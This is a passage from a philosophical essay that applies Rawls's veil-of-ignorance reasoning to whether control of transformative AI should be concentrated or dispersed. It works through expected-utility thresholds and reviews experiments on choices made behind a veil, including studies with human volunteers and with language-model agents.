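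Both threats look plausible. Even the optimistic post treats a terrible ruler as a serious possibility. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey does not show whether sharing control would raise or lower the danger. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, despite the lack of scientific consensus on its probability. But a government could try to meet that obligation either by centralising control or by preventing anyone from having too much control.

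Perhaps people can judge whether a threat is credible without estimating its probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik proposes that a threat can be plausible because, for example, it resembles past cases or fits well with other knowledge. Judged by past cases, a bad ruler is the more credible threat, since history contains many bad rulers and no example of a private person destroying a civilisation. This counts in favour of B, but new technology can create dangers without precedent, so a lack of past cases is only weak evidence of safety.

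If the parties do use probabilities, the cut-off can make tiny differences decisive. Suppose they ignore any threat with a chance below 1 per cent. They choose B if the chance of a bad controller is 1.1 per cent and the chance that dispersed control fails is 0.9 per cent, and A if the figures are reversed. They would need to know each probability to within a fraction of a percentage point, which is more precision than they need to calculate expected utility in most cases.

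*There is no core to precaution* objects more broadly that no single rule captures precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation, taken together, match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. To give an invented example, a captain might keep well away from a reef, check the ship's position in two ways, and slow down in fog, and none of these alone would be the rule of caution. People who share control of AI could likewise limit what any holder can do, test new systems in stages, and keep the ability to shut them down. That seems sensible advice for running B, but it doesn't show the parties how to choose between A and B.

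### The option of not building

The 1998 Wingspread statement, a well-known version of the precautionary principle, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. It also says that people should examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. The parties could likewise consider a rule against building transformative AI at all.

Suppose the typical person then keeps today's income, so the outcome is always 1. Under maximin, this option is better, since 1 is more than 0.1. But hardly anyone would call today's typical income of $3,500 a year a satisfactory minimum, so Rawls's guaranteed-minimum condition fails, and so does his argument for using maximin. The parties would also have to consider people who die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

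Not building may not be safe either. Somebody would have to enforce a ban everywhere, perhaps with the same surveillance that makes wide access worrying. A secret project that succeeded would have no rivals, and its leaders could take sole control. The worst outcome of not building is then also 0.1, so all three options tie.

Expected utility can compare them, but the answer depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose a party values income at x/(1 + x), which levels off as income rises. If a failure leaves people with 0.1 times today's income, this party prefers B to a perfectly enforced ban as long as the chance of failure is below 53 per cent. If failure is ten times as bad as an ordinary life today is good, the limit falls to about 8 per cent.

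*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a similar choice for a social planner deciding whether to build transformative AI that might cause immediate extinction. A planner who is strongly averse to risk accepts almost no chance of extinction. A planner who is less averse accepts much larger risks if the value of consumption grows without limit. Faster growth after AI arrives also raises the acceptable risk. So does greater patience, because extinction would come at once while the growth would continue for a long time. People who agree on the probability of extinction can therefore still disagree about whether to build the AI.

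Waiting may be better than building now or never building. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance that dispersed control fails from 10 to 5 per cent. On the same levelling curve, with failure at 0.1, a person with 50 years to live would lose by waiting, because they would lose more from ten years at today's income than they would gain from the lower risk. Everyone born after the delay would gain. The parties do not know their generation, so they have more reason to wait than most people alive now, provided the delay makes the technology safer.

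### Weighing one risk against the other

Without a ban, the choice is again between A and B. As before, let q be the chance of a bad controller, and let r be the chance that dispersed control fails. Let t be the earlier threshold for q, which assumed that dispersed control never fails. If both kinds of disaster leave people with 0.1, B has the higher expected utility whenever

q > t + (1 − t)r.

For a party whose curve levels off, q must therefore exceed about 0.025 + 0.975r. If dispersed control has a 5 per cent chance of failure, B is better only when the chance of a bad controller is above 7.4 per cent. The table gives the thresholds for other cases.

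| How a party values income | B is better above this chance of a bad controller, if B never fails | If B has a 5% chance of failure | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every extra dollar counts the same | 70% | 72% | 73% | 76% |
| Every doubling counts the same | 17% | 22% | 26% | 34% |
| Value levels off, as x/(1 + x) | 2.5% | 7.4% | 12% | 22% |

The possibility of failure changes the result most for the party in the last row, which had the strongest reason to choose B. This party cares little about the difference between 30 and 100, so it would choose almost entirely by comparing the two risks, which are probabilities that maximin was meant to let the parties ignore.

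Extra caution does little to strengthen the case for dispersed control. A party who squares the chance of each gain, as in Buchak's theory, would prefer dispersed control if the chance of a bad controller were above 6.2 per cent, instead of 7.4. As caution increases, the threshold approaches 5 per cent, the chance that dispersed control fails, because someone who cared only about avoiding disaster would choose whichever arrangement was less likely to end in one.

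This is still worst-case reasoning, but it has a different basis from Rawls's. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, from risk-avoidance, giving more weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for both the difference principle and the precautionary principle. That seems right here, because when both options could end in disaster, a cautious person needs whatever evidence there is about which disaster is more likely.

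Suppose the parties know only that each risk lies between 1 and 10 per cent. If they cautiously judge each option by its lowest expected value, A is worth about 0.90 to a party whose curve levels off and B about 0.88, so A is slightly better. If the chance of a bad controller could be as high as 30 per cent, A's value falls to about 0.72 and B is clearly better. People who disagree about B are therefore often disagreeing about the upper ends of these ranges, where the evidence is poorest.

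If dispersed control had a 0.1 per cent chance of failure every year, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of failing within 51 years and a 63 per cent chance within 1,000. With a single immortal ruler, most of the risk might come at the beginning, when people find out what the ruler is like. Dispersed control would be safer in the long run only if its yearly risk fell as defences and institutions improved.

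The form of dispersed control therefore matters a great deal. Suppose giving everyone the strongest systems had a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, joint control had a 2 per cent chance, and a sole ruler had a 10 per cent chance of being bad. A party whose utility curve levels off would prefer the sole ruler to wide access, but joint control to both.

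## Experiments on choices made behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi reached opposite conclusions about the original position by argument alone. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested what volunteers choose in simplified versions of it, usually with a little money at stake. Most of these experiments are about income, so they bear only indirectly on control over AI.

### A floor but no ceiling

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they drew from Rawls, that groups behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income and that they would choose the difference principle. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) describe the original procedure in detail in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, which repeats the experiment with AI agents.

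Groups of five students studied four principles for distributing income: make the lowest income as high as possible, make the average as high as possible, raise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or raise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. In four practice rounds, each student picked a principle, the experimenters randomly drew an income for that student from a distribution that fitted the principle, and the student received $1 for every $10,000 of that income. Each group then had to agree on one principle for a larger payment, without seeing the possible incomes beforehand. If the group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

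*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) pools these sessions with later ones in the United States, Canada and Poland. Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, about three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average with no minimum, as Harsanyi would have predicted, and one chose the difference principle. Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, only seven failed to agree, all of them in Poland, where the researchers stopped the discussion after five minutes.

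The groups also set the size of the minimum. In the three North American locations it averaged between $10,300 and $11,300 a year, a little above the experiment's poverty level of $10,000. In Poland it averaged about $19,700. Many students said that nobody should go hungry but that they did not want their own earnings limited. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who had argued in 1973 that Rawls's reasoning supports only insuring against disaster, which costs the better-off much less than making the lowest income as high as possible.

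This is evidence against the difference principle, but weaker evidence against the maximin argument, which Rawls kept separate. The worst a student could face was a smaller payment, so the unacceptable-outcome condition failed and Rawls would not have recommended maximin. The result is harder to reconcile with the guaranteed-minimum condition. Students who had secured a minimum still wanted the highest average they could get, so they plainly cared about gains above it. But they set that minimum near the poverty line, and people guaranteed $105,000 a year might care less about further gains.

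These choices resemble restricted utility, a kind of principle that Rawls later counted among the reasonable liberal views, in a passage quoted by the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014). An advocate of concentrated control with a promised floor could therefore welcome them. But the students knew that the experimenters would pay whatever the chosen principle required. They did not have to consider whether someone with sole control of the money would keep paying, and their choice did not require them to give up a vote or any other liberty.

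### Saving the greater number

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. People who had first reasoned from behind a veil made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and decisions about how self-driving cars should behave. They were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

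A hypothetical case shows how a veil can have this effect. A hospital has enough oxygen for either one patient who needs a lot or nine who each need a little. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten has a 90 per cent chance of living if the doctors treat the nine, and 10 per cent if they treat the one. Maximin doesn't favour either choice because the worst outcome of both is death, just as it didn't favour either kind of control over AI when both could end in catastrophe.

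Huang and colleagues report that impartial thinking caused the effect, and that anchoring (the pull of an earlier answer), reasoning about probabilities and merely taking another person's perspective do not explain it. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that the findings support consequentialism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best results. This seems too quick, because the experiments gave participants an equal chance of being each person, which is Harsanyi's version of the veil and one that Rawls rejected. Also, when the main question is how many people live, the parties have few other interests to weigh against the number of lives saved.

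The experiments suggest that people behind a veil would care how many are harmed as well as how badly. In the case of AI, they would count both the people who might die waiting for new cures and the far larger number who might live under a bad ruler.

### An AI assistant for the worst-off

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people online and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from four fields, some much denser than others, with an AI assistant that could add to the harvest. The participant chose, for the whole group, whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the best fields, or help those with the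 worst. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not.

| Study | Recruited | What was different | Odds of helping the worst-off behind the veil, compared with knowing one's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times as high |
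| 5 | 235 | The principles were called only "A" and "B" | No reliable difference |

If 40 per cent of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would make that 63 per cent behind the veil. The figure of 9.3 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are the better guide. The fifth study may have found no effect because people need a verbal description before they think about a principle in moral terms, which is how Weidinger and colleagues interpret the result. It was also the smallest of the five and might have missed a modest effect.

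In the first study, whether a participant behind the veil mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for about 6.5 per cent and political views for even less. An earlier experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, is consistent with these results. Her participants gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

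Rawls's parties, however, choose as trustees rather than out of fairness. The study therefore gives good support to using a veil to help real people decide impartially, but little to the claim that a cautious trustee would use maximin. It could hardly have given that claim more support, because the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, which gave nobody much reason to be cautious.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices. After the game, they gave participants new fields and asked what each would choose in another round. In the second study, some people had gained from choosing to help the worst-off but would now lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by it switched,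 whether or not they had chosen behind the veil.

This comes close to a test of Rawls's strains of commitment, and the result is encouraging for him because the choice to help the worst-off lasted better. But the extra round was hypothetical, so people lost nothing by sticking to a principle, and a third of that group still gave it up.

One anonymous person decided for everyone in this design, an accidental parallel with concentrated control. Most people behind the veil used that power to help the worst-off. A real controller of AI would not be behind a veil, and is more like the participants who knew which field they had. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that future studies test whether people choose differently when one party already owns the AI system, or when the system is more capable. They also suggest offering a principle that combines a guaranteed minimum with a large total. Most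 of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred this kind of principle, but the harvesting game left it out.

### Who can stand behind a veil?

Rawls was asking what his idealised parties would have reason to choose, not predicting how students would behave. So even if every volunteer ignored the worst case, he could still say that they had reasoned badly.

Volunteers also know who they are. One of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students planned to be making "a hell of a lot of money" after the age of fifty and did not want an average income. In some sessions, the experimenters told students that their pay would depend on how well they did an unnamed task. One student said they were confident of earning well in the outside world but had no idea whether their skills would be worth anything in the experiment. Withholding the task hides people's prospects in the experiment from them quite effectively,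 but they still know their religion and whether they like taking risks.

An opinion poll on who should control advanced AI would have the same weakness, without the random draw to offset it. Respondents would know their country, their job and roughly how AI is likely to affect them. In the harvesting game, knowing which field they had was enough to change people's answers.

Most of the participants also came from a few rich countries. Everyone in Weidinger and colleagues' first study lived in the United Kingdom, and the other four studies used the same criteria for participants. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers as hoping that others will repeat the work across a wider range of regions and cultures. A global original position would need that wider range, since most of the people AI will affect live outside these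 countries.

Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a wealthy person behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person. He wonders whether large language models, which have no class, nationality or childhood, might come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser. He adds that they may just repeat the views of the people who wrote most of their training text, or the views their developers rewarded.

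In the AI version of the income experiment, Deck and colleagues put language models into groups of five. Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. They conclude that AI groups agree more than people do, but part of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the human sessions. Seven of the human groups reached no agreement, and these were probably the same seven Polish groups whose discussions the researchers cut short. Excluding groups that failed to agree, the figures are 29 of 30 for AI and 23 of 27 for people, which narrows the gap from about 20 percentage points to about 11.

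The results also varied with the model and the language. Groups built on Chinese models chose to maximize the lowest income in 14 of 33 cases, compared with 4 of 33 for groups built on American models. When Deck and colleagues wrote the agents' descriptions in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. Rawls's parties are supposed to reach the same conclusion whoever they are, so these agents seem to be poor substitutes for them, and no better placed than people to say who should control AI.

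### Choosing how many people must agree

An experiment on voting rules comes closer to putting control itself behind a veil, although its designers do not describe it that way. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested a theory that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock published in 1962. The theory says that a group deciding how many members must approve a decision faces two costs: members may have to live with decisions they dislike if few must approve, and the group spends more time and effort reaching agreement if many must. Buchanan and Tullock thought a rational person would pick the rule with the lowest total cost.

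Seventeen groups of five people played nine rounds. In each round, the group had to choose one point on a grid, and each member lost money according to its distance from their own preferred point. One member proposed points and collected votes, and the group paid a fee for each vote. Before anyone knew their preferred point, the group chose how many of the five votes a proposal would need. A rule of one vote would let the proposer decide alone. The table shows the average number of votes that participants wanted to require.

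| Loss for each unit of distance | Fee of $0.50 a vote | Fee of $1 | Fee of $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.78 | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| $0.25 | 3.06 | 2.53 | 2.16 |
| $0.50 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People wanted to require more votes when a bad decision would hurt more, and fewer when votes were expensive, roughly as the theory predicts. No group required all five votes. That was probably wise, because requiring all five would let one member block good decisions, just as letting any one of seven bodies block the use of an AI system would often stop proper uses too.

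The right-hand column should worry supporters of dispersed control. When agreement was expensive, people were willing to let about two members out of five decide for everyone, even at the highest loss. Some groups may have let a single member decide. Hoffer and Niederjohn write that groups chose rules of two, three or four votes, but their results also list one-vote rules in three of the nine rounds. They report that groups earned more money under rules that required fewer votes. The figures for one-vote rules look wrong, since two of them exceed the $150 that five people could earn in a round, but groups with two-vote rules mostly did earn more than those with three- or four-vote rules.

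So people will give up some of their say to get things done when the stakes are low. In this experiment, nobody could lose more than $30 in a round, and the group chose a new rule a few minutes later. Under Buchanan and Tullock's theory, the possibility of a cruel ruler whom nobody could remove would be a very strong reason not to let one person decide, and a rational chooser would accept a great deal of slow and expensive negotiation to avoid that risk. The first column of the table fits the theory, since people demanded more votes as their possible losses grew. But even the largest of those losses was tiny compared with what people could lose under a ruler who stays for life.
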